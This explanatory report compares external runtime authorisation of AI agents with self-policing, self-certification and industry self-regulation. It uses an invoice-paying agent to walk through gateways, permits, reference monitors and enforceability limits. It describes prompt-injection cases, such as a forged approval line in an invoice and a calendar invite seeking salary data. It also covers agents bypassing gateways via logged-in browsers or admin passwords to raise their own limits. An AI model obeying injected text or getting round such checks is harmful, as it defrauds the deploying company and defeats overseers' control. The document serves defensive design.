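# External runtime enforcement and self-certification of autonomous systems, compared with oversight in aviation and finance

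## What is being compared?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Aircraft autopilots and automated trading programs are familiar examples. A newer example is the AI agent, which uses a language model to pursue a goal by operating other software. Whoever deploys such a system authorizes it to do some things and not others, and engineers, companies and governments disagree about how best to keep it within those limits.

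Suppose an AI agent pays a company's invoices. It reads suppliers' emailed bills, checks each one against the company's orders, and submits a payment request to the payment system. The agent can pay bills of up to $10,000 on its own, but the finance manager must approve anything larger. Then a bill for $48,000 arrives. This example is invented, but according to Observer's opinion piece *Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton Call for A.I. Safeguards* (2026), firms are already connecting agents to email, customer records and payment systems, with no agreed view of what proper oversight looks like.

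The company can try to hold the agent to its limit in three ways. It can put the limit in the instructions the model receives before it starts work, and trust the model to obey. It can trust the agent's maker, who has tested the product and declares that it respects spending limits. Or it can set the limit in the payment system, which blocks any request from the agent above $10,000 unless the manager has approved it.

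Each case requires something different to go right that morning. With instructions alone, the model has to apply its limit correctly while reading the invoice, which may contain text written to mislead it, such as a line claiming that the manager has already approved the sum. Security researchers call this prompt injection. With the maker's declaration, the tests must have covered something like this bill. With the limit in the payment system, the payment fails even if the model is wrong about everything, provided that the agent has no other way to move money and that whoever entered the limit entered it correctly.

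If the manager approved every payment by hand, the agent would hardly be autonomous, and the manager might well stop reading the requests. In *Back to the Future*, a post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo warn that people who receive too many requests from an agent learn to click "allow" by reflex.

### The terms

A language model produces text. To move money, an agent has to make a tool call, which is a request that outside software do something. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) define tool calls broadly to include reading as well as writing, so looking up a supplier's bank details counts as much as paying the supplier. They treat the call as the natural place for control because that is where a plan turns into an action with effects outside the model.

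The payment system then has to authenticate the request and decide whether to authorise it. NIST defines authentication as verifying the identity of a user, process or device. Authorisation is the decision that this actor may take this action. Proof that the $48,000 request came from the invoice agent is not by itself a good reason to pay it. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) treat the two separately in their questions to industry, and ask how to limit an agent to the least privilege it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will need to do. Existing permissions are often crude. As Surapani and colleagues point out, a standard permission to send email does not specify the recipient or the task. A permission to "make payments" would likewise leave out the payee and the purpose.

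Authorisation has another sense that causes confusion. NIST's glossary entry *authorization* includes both the checking of a single requested action and a senior official's decision to let a whole system operate and to accept the risk. A company that signs off its invoice agent in January has authorised it in the wider sense, without deciding anything about a particular bill in March. Much of the comparison between runtime checks and certification is between these two kinds of decision. In this report, "authorisation" on its own means the decision about a particular action.

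Authority also differs from ability. In *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, Bucci and Lu argue that no automated system generates its own authority and that it can only exercise what a person or organisation has granted. They write that systems act to the limits of what they can do when nothing in the design enforces the difference. For example, an invoice agent whose login has no payment limit can pay any amount.

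The three ways of holding the agent to its limit now have names:

- **Self-policing** means that the system keeps to its limits through its own training and instructions, with nothing outside it able to refuse an action.
- **Self-certification** is a company's declaration that its own system or controls meet a requirement.
- **Runtime enforcement** means checking actions while the system operates, with the power to refuse, change or stop them. Software that only records what the agent did is not enforcement, however complete the record.

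A company that distrusts the maker's word can ask for independent certification instead. This is an outside body's finding that a system or a set of controls meets a standard, usually made before use and again at intervals afterwards. Standards bodies clearly distinguish it from self-certification, which they call a supplier's declaration. In NIST's *Supplier's Declaration of Conformity*, the organisation that provides the product also assesses it and gives written assurance that it conforms. Under the scheme in StandardsPortal's *Conformity assessment approaches*, a manufacturer may test and inspect its own product and declare that it conforms, but only a third party can certify it. Strictly speaking, "self-certification" is therefore a contradiction in terms, though it is in common use.

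### Outside the system, and independent of its maker

Suppose the developer sells the invoice agent together with a gateway, a separate program that receives every tool call and can refuse it. The model cannot persuade the gateway to allow a call, because the gateway compares a number with a limit and does not rely on claims in the invoice. The gateway is an external check because it runs outside the system it constrains. But it is not an independent check, because the developer wrote it, updates it, and could loosen it next month if customers complain about refused payments. An independent check is one whose operator does not answer to the developer or the user of the system.

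An accounting firm that examined the agent last spring is in roughly the opposite position. It is separate from the developer, but it has no control in place today to stop the agent from moving money.

Both properties come in degrees. Permission Protocol's *Why Authorization Must Be External to Autonomous Systems* (2026), a note from a company that sells an approval gate for software changes, counts a decision as external only if it comes from an authority that the agent cannot impersonate, modify or bypass. A separate process on the same machine is not enough. In the note's example, a human must approve each release by a coding agent. If the agent also has the password to a service account that can give approvals, it can approve its own work, so the rule is not external in any useful sense. Similarly, an invoice agent with an administrator's password to the payment system could raise its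 own limit to $50,000 and then pay the bill.

NIST's *Conformity Assessment Basics* provides a scale for independence. The first party is the maker, the second party is the buyer or user, and a third party has no interest in the dealings between them. Government is a fourth category, with its own role where regulation applies. A limit in the company's own payment software is therefore independent of the agent's developer but not of the company, whose managers can lift it. A limit enforced by the company's bank is harder for the developer or the company to change, although the company is the bank's customer and may have chosen the limit itself.

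Nick Leeson brought down the British bank Barings in 1995 with hidden trading losses of about £827 million. As Observer recounts, he ran the bank's trading in Singapore and also controlled the back office that recorded and settled his trades. The back office was formally separate from trading and should have provided an outside check, but Leeson was in charge of both. An internal audit had flagged this weakness the year before. The auditors could report the problem but could not stop a trade, and management did not deal with it promptly.

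Any comparison needs one column for the difference between finding a fault and being able to block an action, and another for timing. In the table, the "resource owner" is whoever runs what the agent acts on, here the payment system or the bank.

| Arrangement | Outside the system? | Independent of developer and user? | When does it act? | Can it stop a single action? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-policing by the agent | No | No | At each action | Only if the model itself declines |
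| Developer's declaration (self-certification) | Yes, but it assesses the product, not each action | No | Before use | No |
| Developer's own gateway | Yes | No | At each action | Yes |
| Resource owner's gateway | Yes | Of the developer, usually; of the user, only if another organisation such as a bank runs it | At each action | Yes |
| Hired auditor | Yes | Partly: the client often chooses and pays | Before use, at intervals or afterwards | No |
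| Regulator | Yes | Yes, in principle | Before use where the law requires approval; otherwise afterwards | Rarely, though it may be able to order the whole system out of use |

Of these, only a gateway that an outside organisation runs is both independent and able to stop a payment as it happens. That organisation has limited information, however. A bank, for example, can see the amount, account and payee, but not whether the goods arrived. The two gateway rows also describe the same arrangement when a developer runs its own agents on its own computers, because the developer is then the maker, user and resource owner.

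An auditor can be "partly" independent to very different degrees. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside assessment of the leading AI companies, makes independence depend on disclosed financial ties, standard terms that prevent companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and cooling-off periods for people who move between industry and audit jobs. Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, doubts that a market of competing auditors can put safety ahead of speed and cost. Financial Express, in *Question mark over AI giants’ audits*, questions what an auditor's independence amounts to if a company can block a material finding because it dislikes the wording.

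### Three positions

Permission Protocol holds that a system which controls its own authorisation has none, because a constraint is void once the constrained party can alter it or satisfy it by itself. On this view, more capable systems need firmer enforcement because they have more ways to satisfy a rule incorrectly. The company has a product to sell, but people without one reach similar conclusions. Burak Oktenli, writing on military systems for the Modern War Institute, starts from a cyberattack on roughly thirty organisations that an AI developer disclosed in November 2025. The attackers had persuaded a model that it was taking part in an authorised defensive exercise. Oktenli argues that safeguards inside a system share that system's blind spots, so the binding check should be somewhere an adversary cannot reach by persuasion. He would still keep the model's own safeguards as a first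 layer.

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) states the same view more exactly, in terms of probability. An instruction never to send emails makes an email less likely, but can't block one that the agent proposes anyway. If instructions failed on one oversized bill in a thousand, a company that received five thousand such bills a year should expect about five wrong payments. Surapani and colleagues assume only that language models are unreliable judges of their own authority, not that they are hostile. They conclude that a model's output should inform the authorisation decision but not determine it.

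Others want the agent to know the rules and weigh them when it decides. In *Governing AI that actually listens*, Mavračić argues that central oversight platforms sit outside the agent's reasoning and cannot act at the moment of decision. He also argues that they fail when one agent starts ten more or when ten thousand run across several countries. He compares the agent to an employee, whom nobody should hold responsible for crossing a boundary that no one had explained. *Think Before You Act* (2026) develops a scholarly version of this idea. It places governance in the agent's reasoning, in contrast to external layers that intercept an action after the reasoning is over, and presents this approach as a complement to system-wide oversight.

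The invoice case shows the appeal. A payment gateway will approve a $9,000 payment to a known supplier, but an agent that understood why the company has limits might notice that the same bill came in last week. However, Bucci and Lu observe that older systems of delegation relied on people who could interpret an ambiguous order, ask for clarification or decline to act. They argue that automated systems do not replicate this judgment.

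It is not entirely clear how far Mavračić disagrees with the advocates of external checks. His main targets are inventories, checklists and dashboards, none of which would stop a payment either. The rule layer that he wants to travel with each agent is supposed to block actions. In his example of an insulin device, it suppresses a risky dose and alerts a clinician. But the phrase "inside the agent" covers two importantly different designs. The layer could be separate code that the model cannot override, which would make it an external check located close to the model, or something the model reads and takes into account, which would make it self-policing.

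A third group thinks that companies should police themselves. When President Trump praised "self-policing" in September 2026, as AP reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, he was talking about firms that had just signed a voluntary White House accord, not about models that restrain themselves. Self-regulation is the clearer word for what firms do. The Cato Institute defends self-regulation in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, arguing that rules can keep up with a fast-changing technology if companies may choose their own auditors, without a government licensing scheme. The Federal Trade Commission could also pursue a company that broke its public promises. Cato concedes that the accord does not settle who decides whether a company's controls are "robust", or what happens to a new laboratory that never signed.

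The other argument for self-regulation is self-interest. Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* describes the AI companies as hostages of one another and cites the American nuclear industry as a precedent. Public support for nuclear power fell from 69% in 1977 to 46% in 1979, the year of the Three Mile Island accident. One plant's failure hurt every operator, and that December the industry set up its own body to improve operating safety. The article recommends a similar arrangement for AI to supplement government regulation. Critics of the accord were less hopeful in interviews with AP. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, was sceptical of putting so much faith in self-policing, and Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society said that only robust legal liability, regulation and a change in the competitive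 race would reduce the risks.

Self-regulation of this kind concerns a company's procedures, so nobody on a board committee sees the $48,000 bill when it arrives. Someone could consistently support both self-regulation by AI companies and a hard limit in the payment system, but they would still have to say who should run the limit.

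## How does a runtime authorisation check work?

The $48,000 bill can illustrate the parts of a runtime authorisation check in order. Suppose the bill is genuine, the finance manager is willing to approve it, and the company has put a gateway in front of its payment system.

### One payment, from request to record

The agent reads the bill, finds the matching order and produces a tool call to pay the supplier $48,000. The call specifies the bank account and invoice number, but no money has moved yet.

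The call arrives at the enforcement point, here the gateway. The gateway holds the only login that the payment system accepts. If the agent had its own login, it could skip the gateway and all the steps below.

The gateway first puts the request into a standard form, because a program can write the same payment in many ways, with the fields in another order or a stray space at the end. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026), a design for such a gateway, shows three differently written requests to send one email being reduced to the same text. The gateway then computes a hash of that text, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the text changes. Later steps refer to the payment by its fingerprint. If someone swaps the account number after the approval, the new fingerprint doesn't match the approved one.

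The check next needs facts about the request. Surapani and colleagues list the chain of people and programs behind it, the operation, its target, its arguments, the scope of the delegated authority, the time and session, and evidence of what prompted the request. In this case, the finance manager authorised the agent to pay supplier invoices within the $10,000 limit. The target is the company's main account, and the arguments are the payee, the account number and the amount. An email received from outside the company this morning prompted the request.

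The gateway should look up the manager's approval in the company's approvals database and the bank details in its supplier file. If it instead accepts the agent's statement that the manager has approved, it may be relying on a false line that the agent read in an invoice. Surapani and colleagues warn about access rules that depend on "attributes produced by the very model" they govern.

A decision service, often a separate program that several gateways share, compares the facts with the company's rules. Bucci and Lu distinguish deciding from enforcing and describe confusing the two as a common cause of failure, since a company can write a sensible rule but have nothing that applies it. Here the amount is over $10,000 and the database holds no approval, so the service defers the payment until the manager responds. Her screen should show more than "Allow this action?", which hides what authority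 she is lending. Surapani and colleagues would show her the operation, the arguments and the sources that influenced the request, and let her approve it once, narrow it or refuse it; in this case, she approves it once.

The decision service now issues a permit, a signed message containing the payment's fingerprint, an expiry time and a unique number. The permit can be used only once, for that payment. *Computation Is Not Authority* (Das, 2026) proposes checks that run on protected hardware. Whoever presents the permit would also have to prove possession of a separate secret key, so that a copy of the permit is useless by itself.

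Just before the money moves, the payment system rechecks the permit's signature, fingerprint and expiry time, whether anyone has already used it, and whether the rules have changed since the decision. It does this because the company could have cancelled the supplier's contract a moment earlier. A cancellation can still arrive in the short gap between this check and the payment. Bucci and Lu call this race unavoidable, and they want organisations to decide beforehand whether an action already under way may finish.

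Das's test software marks the permit as used before it carries out the action. If it crashes between the two steps, it may be unclear whether the payment went out. Retrying might then pay the supplier twice, but not retrying might leave the supplier unpaid. One remedy Das suggests is an idempotency key, a number that lets the receiving system recognise a repeat of the same payment.

Finally, the gateway signs a record of the request, the version of the rules, the decision and the time. Each record also includes the fingerprint of the one before it, so altering an old record breaks the chain. Such records can prove that the holder of the manager's key approved the payment, but not that she understood it. Surapani and colleagues regard proof of intent as an unsolved problem, because a person approves a general task and a model then chooses the steps.

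### When the decision service is down

If the decision service crashes on the afternoon the bill falls due, the gateway receives the payment request but no decision on it. A fail-closed gateway then refuses the payment, while a fail-open gateway makes it.

Bucci and Lu argue that the system should refuse by default whenever it can't establish that an action is authorised, including during network outages. Fatmi tested 200 requests during timeouts or an emergency shutdown, and every one was refused or deferred. Das requires the same behaviour and says a timeout must never count as approval.

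The idea is decades old. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* illustrates "fail-safe defaults" with a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders can't enter and insiders may use only in an emergency. Refusal is not always the safe choice, since the door has to open for the people inside during a fire. Refusing a payment may cost the company a late fee, but a machine delivering insulin or flying an aircraft may do harm by stopping. Its designers therefore have to choose a safe state rather than block every command.

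The people who run the business also have to be able to tolerate refusals. If one crashed program stops every $40 bill, someone will soon look for a way to switch off the gateway. For frequent, low-risk actions, Das would let a check use a recent copy of the rules for a short time, as long as the final verification stays in place. Anything new or uncertain would go to a fuller check or fail. Bucci and Lu accept that organisations sometimes relax enforcement, but they want someone to authorise it explicitly and document it as a risk decision.

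### The reference monitor

Security engineers worked out the basic requirements for such a check before there were AI agents. The standard starting point is *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force that set out the idea of a reference monitor. This component must check every attempt by a program to reach protected data or devices. The programs it constrains must be unable to alter or bypass it, and it must be simple enough for people to verify that it works correctly.

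Our gateway meets the last requirement only if it stays simple. Comparing $48,000 with $10,000 takes a line of code that anyone can inspect. A second language model that judges whether each payment looks reasonable might catch some odd bills, but it can serve only as a first filter because, as Surapani and colleagues point out, nobody can formally verify a model's behaviour against arbitrary hostile inputs.

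The requirement that the check run on every attempt is usually called complete mediation, a name from Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." For an AI agent, every tool call is an access. The hard part is finding all the routes an agent could use. Das lists direct calls to a service, the command line, a web browser and alternative plug-ins. If the invoice agent can use a browser in which a clerk has already logged in to the bank, it can pay the bill there without going through the gateway. Das admits that a software library cannot prove that a company has closed every route around the gateway, since that depends on how the company has set up its systems.

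Saltzer and Schroeder also set out least privilege, the principle that each program and user should have only the privileges needed for the job. Surapani and colleagues apply it to agents. A company can restrict which tools an agent has, which arguments it may use, how much data a tool returns to it, and what authority it can hand to a helper agent. The invoice agent needs to pay suppliers on file but not to add new ones. If it finds a route around the gateway, these narrower permissions limit the damage.

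### The confused deputy

In 1988 Norm Hardy described a weakness that a correct login does not prevent. A compiler, a program that translates other programs, had permission to write to a protected directory because it kept usage statistics there. A user told it to save output under the name of the billing file in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. The user had no right to change that file, but the compiler could do so using permission it had been given for a different purpose. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy.

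Surapani and colleagues describe how the same failure could occur with invoices. A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, which requires only reading. One message contains a request for payment. The agent forwards the request to a second agent that handles finance, but leaves out the read-only restriction. The second agent has a valid login, so the payment tool makes the payment. The payment service can confirm which program called it, but it cannot detect that a stranger's email prompted the call.

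In one example, a user asks a calendar assistant to summarise the week's meetings, and one invitation includes a request to send the user's salary information to an outside address. The enforcement software permits this task only to read the calendar, and it labels the invitation's text as untrusted. When the assistant requests the salary from the personnel system, the software blocks the request because that system is outside the task and the instruction came from untrusted text. It also blocks the outgoing email on similar grounds.

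No part of the software had to recognise the invitation as an attack, which is an advantage over filters that search for suspicious wording. However, the trace is a worked example, not an experiment. It also assumes that the untrusted label stays attached when the model rewords or summarises the text, which Surapani and colleagues list as an open research problem.

In another approach, called object capabilities, a program receives a separate reference for each thing it may use instead of holding general authority. Hardy's compiler would have needed the user to supply a reference to the billing file, and the user didn't have one. Surapani and colleagues found no agent framework that applied this approach all the way from the original user to the final tool.

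### What the 2026 designs add

The review by Surapani and colleagues draws on 89 sources and proposes seven requirements for authorising agents. Applied to the invoice agent, they are:

1. The company can trace each payment to the people and programs whose authority it used.
2. Someone has stated explicitly which operations, payees and period the agent's authority covers.
3. When the agent hands work to another agent, the authority never grows.
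4. The agent cannot combine several permitted sources to learn something that its task does not justify.
5. Authority ends when the task ends or someone cancels it, even if the login is still valid.
6. An independent control can refuse or change each call before it takes effect.
7. The records resist tampering and lead back to a person.

The list is a proposal, and the reviewers don't claim it is complete. Their comparison with ten families of existing mechanisms is mainly useful for showing where the gaps are. No family fully covered the fourth requirement. An agent might legitimately read supplier emails, purchase orders and payment dates, and infer from them a takeover that the company has kept secret. A check that examines one call at a time would approve every step.

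They also apply the requirements to Amazon's Bedrock Agents, a commercial platform. Every call goes through a permission check, and the platform's records show which agent role made it but not which employee the agent was acting for. An illustrative workflow between two organisations with no shared login system or rules met none of the seven requirements. The usual failure was that one component passed a credential to the next without the task that justified it.

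Fatmi's *Faramesh* focuses on the sixth requirement. The program that carries out an action accepts only a permit that matches the action's fingerprint. Fatmi, of Faramesh Labs, tested a prototype on one workstation. Half of the decisions took no more than 2.24 milliseconds, and 95% took no more than 9.61. All 10,000 attempts to call a tool directly failed, as did all 10,000 attempts to reuse an old permit for a new purpose.

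Fatmi reports coverage of 0.9993 in normal operation, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that nobody can bypass the gateway. Coverage is defined as the share of execution attempts that did not run without a valid permit, so taken literally, the figure means that seven in every 10,000 attempts ran without one. Fatmi attributes the difference to deliberately injected faults and malformed requests. If those requests ran, the gateway failed to block them, and if they did not, the figure doesn't measure coverage as Fatmi defines it.

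Agents can also acquire new powers through calls that the gateway has correctly approved. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, give the example of a task that may spend $20 on one isolated computer with read-only access. The price, order and delivery receipt are all correct, but the provider returns an administrator's credential with access to outside networks. A spending limit would not catch this. Their design quarantines whatever the provider returns, uses the provider's own records to establish what the resource can do, and requires a new authorisation before the agent can use it. The same rule covers free resources and refunds that leave the credential working.

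Zhu and Wang's software accepted all 20 harmless sequences in their main test and rejected all 40 unsafe ones, across 810 events. A separate checker agreed on those 60 sequences and on another 40, and it rejected all 89 records that Zhu and Wang had tampered with. In a smaller trial with Docker, software that runs programs in isolated containers, both harmless cases finished and none of the 16 unsafe ones added an unauthorised start request. These conformance tests show that the software follows its specification on prepared cases, but they give little evidence of how it would handle an attacker who looks for a case nobody prepared. Zhu and Wang also prove eight safety properties, on assumptions that include complete mediation and authentic information from the provider.

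All these designs take the agent's limit as given, but the reasons for trusting an agent can expire. Suppose the company set the $10,000 limit after testing the invoice agent, and the developer then replaced the underlying model. The test results would still be genuine, but they would describe a model the agent no longer uses. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) proposes reducing the agent's authority when such evidence stops applying and restoring it when new evidence arrives, up to a ceiling set by the person who delegated the authority.

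Shajari's main example is a trading agent. A gateway approves an order under version 41 of the agent's authority, and the order waits in a queue. New evidence then reduces the agent's trading limit and creates version 42. When the order leaves the queue, the enforcement point rejects it, although nobody has edited the policy. Shajari tested the approach in one trading setup with a simulated broker and does not claim that the results apply to other fields.

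This idea brings certification and runtime checks closer together, because a test result can directly change an agent's current permissions. It also gives power to whoever supplies the evidence, so a developer that tests its own model would partly control how much authority the model receives, even if the customer runs the gateway.

An outside verifier may also need private information to judge a request. A bank can't easily tell whether a payment fits a company's purchasing rules, and the company may not want to show the bank its contracts. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026), in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, propose using a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The company would prove that the request satisfies a specific version of its rules, and the bank would verify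 the proof without reading the contracts. Their working prototype covers only selected parts of the design and leaves out the component that ties a proof to current conditions. They also note that the system might still carry out a different action from the one it proved to be authorised.

Das addresses that gap with two separate checks. A protected component decides whether to issue a permit, and a second component at the point of action compares the permit with the action about to be taken. In Das's example, an attacker changes an approved $50 refund to $5,000, and the altered refund fails the second check. The test software passed all 58 of its tests, with a median delay of about 0.4 milliseconds. However, it is ordinary Python code, and Das states that it does not demonstrate hardware isolation, so the feature the proposal is named after is still untested.

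Das's document is not a standard but an individual Internet-Draft, a working paper submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Drafts expire after six months unless someone replaces them, and under its opening notice this one should be cited only as work in progress. Das also has patent applications pending on parts of the design. According to Surapani and colleagues, whose survey of standards runs to 16 August 2026, no standard requires an agent's calls to pass through an independent check or specifies where that check should sit.

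### Who could hold the enforcement point

A check's position determines what information it has. Surapani and colleagues compare six positions, from a guard beside the model to a check inside the service that carries out the action. A check near the model can have the whole task and its history, but it will miss a call that takes another route. A check near the resource is harder to avoid but often has only a login and a request. In the calendar example, a gateway at the email service would receive only a valid login and an outside address, so it would have to either block all outside mail or let this message through.

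Choosing where to put the check partly determines who runs it, because a developer has easy access to the agent's software and a bank controls its accounts. The motives in the table depend on who would bear a loss, which contracts and liability law can change.

| Who runs the check | What it can see | What it may not see | What it has reason to block | Where its interest is weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
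| Developer | The agent's instructions, the steps it took and the text that prompted a call | The customer's orders, budgets and approvals, unless the customer shares them | Failures that would damage the product's reputation or affect many customers | Refusals that make the product look unhelpful |
| Deploying company | Its own orders, approvals, staff roles and rules | The inner workings of a purchased agent | Payments that would cost it money | Actions that profit the company and harm others |
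| Owner of the resource, such as a bank | The account, payee, amount and payment history | The task, and whether the goods arrived | Fraud it may have to refund, and damage to its own systems | Wasteful payments that the customer has validly authorised |
| Third party | Whatever the others send it, possibly from many customers | Anything they withhold, and any call that takes another route | Whatever its contract or the law makes it answer for | Refusals that might lose it the contract |

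The deploying company is best placed to check the $48,000 bill, because it has the order and the approval and would lose the money. It has less reason to stop an agent when the damage falls on someone else. For example, if an agent can make money for the company by collecting data from a site that forbids it, the site's owner has a strong reason to stop the agent. But the owner can block the collection only at its own site, and only if it can tell the agent from ordinary visitors.

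A third party is partly independent of these interests, and it might notice a pattern, such as the same false invoice reaching forty customers. But the other parties have to give it confidential information and send every action through it. If all forty customers use the same fail-closed service, one outage stops payments at all of them.

Surapani and colleagues recommend several layers, since no single position has both the full context and control of the final action. The simplest way to combine them is to let any layer refuse the action. That makes a wrong payment less likely, but each extra layer can also block a correct one.

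Das separates deciding from verifying, which allows a more efficient division of work. The company, which has the order book, issues the permit, and the bank refuses any payment without one. An agent that steals a login could not pay by going straight to the bank. But the bank would still be enforcing the company's judgment. If the supplier file contains a fraudster's account number, the permit will be valid and the fraudster will get the money.

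## What can a runtime check guarantee, and what escapes it?

Better records would stop the payment to that fraudster. But there are rules that no gateway can enforce, and computer scientists have worked out fairly exactly which ones.

### Rules that a monitor can enforce

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider studied monitors that watch a program's steps one at a time and halt the program if the next step would break a rule. Such a monitor can use the program's whole history so far, but not information about what the program will do later or would have done in other circumstances. Firewalls and reference monitors belong to this class. A gateway that refuses a step and lets the program try another also belongs, because that option doesn't add to the rules a monitor can enforce.

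Schneider proved that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties. The term is narrower than "safety" in ordinary speech and means roughly "this never happens". Write σ for a whole run of the program, σ[..i] for its first i steps, and P(σ) for "the run obeys the rule". Then P is a safety property if, for every run σ:

> not P(σ) ⇒ there is a step i such that, for every continuation τ, not P(σ[..i] τ)

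Every violation of a safety property happens by some identifiable step, and nothing the program does afterwards can repair it. For example, "The agent never pays more than $10,000 without approval" is a safety property. The violation is the payment, so the gateway can refuse that step.

In Schneider's example, a program may not send a message after it has read a file. The monitor needs two states. It starts in "no file read", where it allows everything, and moves to "file read" the first time the program reads a file. From then on it blocks sending and allows everything else. A company could use the same monitor to stop its invoice agent from sending email after reading the salary file. The agent could still email a supplier before looking up a salary.

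Rules that require something to happen eventually fall outside this class. One example is "every order we pay for is eventually delivered". However long the company has waited, the goods may still arrive, so a violation never becomes certain. A deadline turns the rule into a safety property, because an undelivered order breaks a thirty-day rule on day thirty-one. The monitor still can't enforce it, though, because the deadline will pass even if the monitor halts the program. Schneider notes more generally that a monitor can enforce a time limit counted in the program's own steps but not one counted in seconds.

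A monitor also can't enforce rules that compare one run with another. Suppose the agent must not reveal to suppliers that the company is short of cash, and it pays a bill a week late. The delay reveals something only if the agent would have paid on time with a full account, and the record of this one run doesn't show whether it would have. Schneider calls such rules information flow.

The usual response is to enforce a stricter rule that implies the one the company wants. If the agent always pays on the due date, the timing reveals nothing about the bank balance, but the company can no longer pay late when it needs to. In the extreme case, a gateway can avoid violating any safety property by refusing every action.

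### Holding an action back

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, asked what a monitor could enforce if it could change the stream of actions as well as stop it. Their edit automaton can suppress and insert actions. They require it to be sound, meaning that the observable actions always obey the rule, and transparent, meaning that a run which already obeys the rule keeps its meaning.

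One example is a market in which an agent that takes some apples must also pay for them, in either order. When the agent takes the apples first, a monitor that can only halt must either allow the action and risk the agent never paying, or halt the agent and risk stopping an honest customer. An edit automaton instead holds back the "take" and releases it together with the payment. If the agent does something else instead of paying, the automaton issues a warning and aborts the deal.

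For runs that eventually end, this method works for any rule that judges each run by itself. The automaton holds actions back until the run so far obeys the rule, then releases them all. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), by the same authors, extended the analysis to programs that may never stop and showed that edit automata can still enforce some rules beyond safety properties.

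A monitor can hold back an action only if the program can continue in the meantime. Ligatti and colleagues prove that even an edit automaton can enforce only safety properties when each action must take effect before the next one and the program may attempt actions in any order. AI agents often work this way. The invoice agent can't match a bill to an order until the order system replies, so the gateway can't hold back the lookup.

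A runtime check can hold back a payment only before the money leaves. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, a preprint on AI agents with irreversible tool calls, Ray (2026) considers the rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. An edit automaton enforces this rule by holding each payment until its confirmation arrives. A gateway that must allow or block each payment immediately can't enforce it, because it can't recall the money if no confirmation follows, and blocking the payment might stop one that the agent was about to confirm.

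A company can therefore enforce more by making actions reversible. If the payment system queues the day's payments and sends them at five o'clock, the gateway can cancel any that are still unconfirmed. Urgent payments lose this protection because they can't wait in the queue. Emails lose it too, since nobody can recall a confidential attachment once a stranger has opened it.

### Twenty payments of £499

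Suppose a company lets an agent buy office supplies, with a limit of £500 per payment, and the agent makes twenty payments of £499 in one day. Every payment passes the check, and the company has spent £9,980.

In *Compositional Policy Violations*, Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) describe a smaller version in which three $90 purchases each pass a $100 limit but together exceed a daily limit of $250. They stress that checking each purchase more accurately would not help, because no single purchase contains the evidence of the violation.

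A daily total is still a safety property, since some particular payment takes the agent over it. The monitor just needs to remember a number. With a daily cap of £2,000, the rule is:

1. At midnight, set *spent* to 0.
2. When the agent asks to pay *v* pounds, check that *v* ≤ 500 and that *spent* + *v* ≤ 2,000.
3. If both hold, add *v* to *spent* and make the payment. Otherwise refuse it.

The first four payments bring *spent* to £1,996. The fifth would bring it to £2,495, so the gateway blocks it and the fifteen after it.

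Rules with this kind of memory are called stateful. Ray keeps a separate counter for each payee and each day, and takes the date from a trusted clock. These counters limit what any one payee receives but not what the agent spends overall, so a company needs a counter for every total it wants to limit.

Agents that work at the same time create another problem, which *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) calls stale authorization. Say two agents share the £2,000 budget and have spent £1,497 of it. Both ask for £499 at the same moment. Each check reads £1,497, calculates £1,996 and approves the request, so the company spends £2,495. To prevent this, the gateway has to read and update the counter in one indivisible step.

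The check can also come too early. In an insurance example from Kurady and colleagues, a manager must review any customer whose losses over five years exceed $250,000. The first document shows $210,000, so the case passes. A later document adds a $75,000 claim, but the check has already run, and the insurer automatically issues a quote to a customer with losses of $285,000. Running the check last would fix this case. But when several totals become final at different stages, Kurady and colleagues argue that no single position is late enough for all of them, and they would recalculate each total from the original documents.

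In their hardest case, which involves no sum, an insurer sends an application to a senior underwriter if it contains three or more irregularities. One application arrives with four. One program corrects an address, another removes a loss as a duplicate, and a third classifies a difference in floor area as too small to matter. The last check counts one irregularity and lets the application through. Each program did its own job, but none was authorized to waive the senior underwriter's review. Going back to the original documents would restore the count of four, but somebody would then have to decide which of the three judgements should stand.

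### Purpose and context

*Bounded Agents* (2026) gives a simpler combination, in which an agent with permission to read a confidential document and to email outsiders reads the document and then sends an email. The two-state monitor would stop that email. But once the invoice agent had read a salary, the monitor would also stop it from emailing any supplier for the rest of the run, even about a missing order number. The company wants to keep salary information from leaving, but the monitor enforces a different rule, that no email leaves after the agent has read a salary.

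To do better, the gateway would need facts that aren't in the request. Besides the task, the source of the content and the delegated authority, *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) lists two matters that a permission for one action can leave unsettled: whether a disclosure depends only on information authorised for that purpose, and whether the person's consent covers the disclosure, including everything disclosed before it. If the agent supplies these facts, the gateway again has to rely on what the agent reports.

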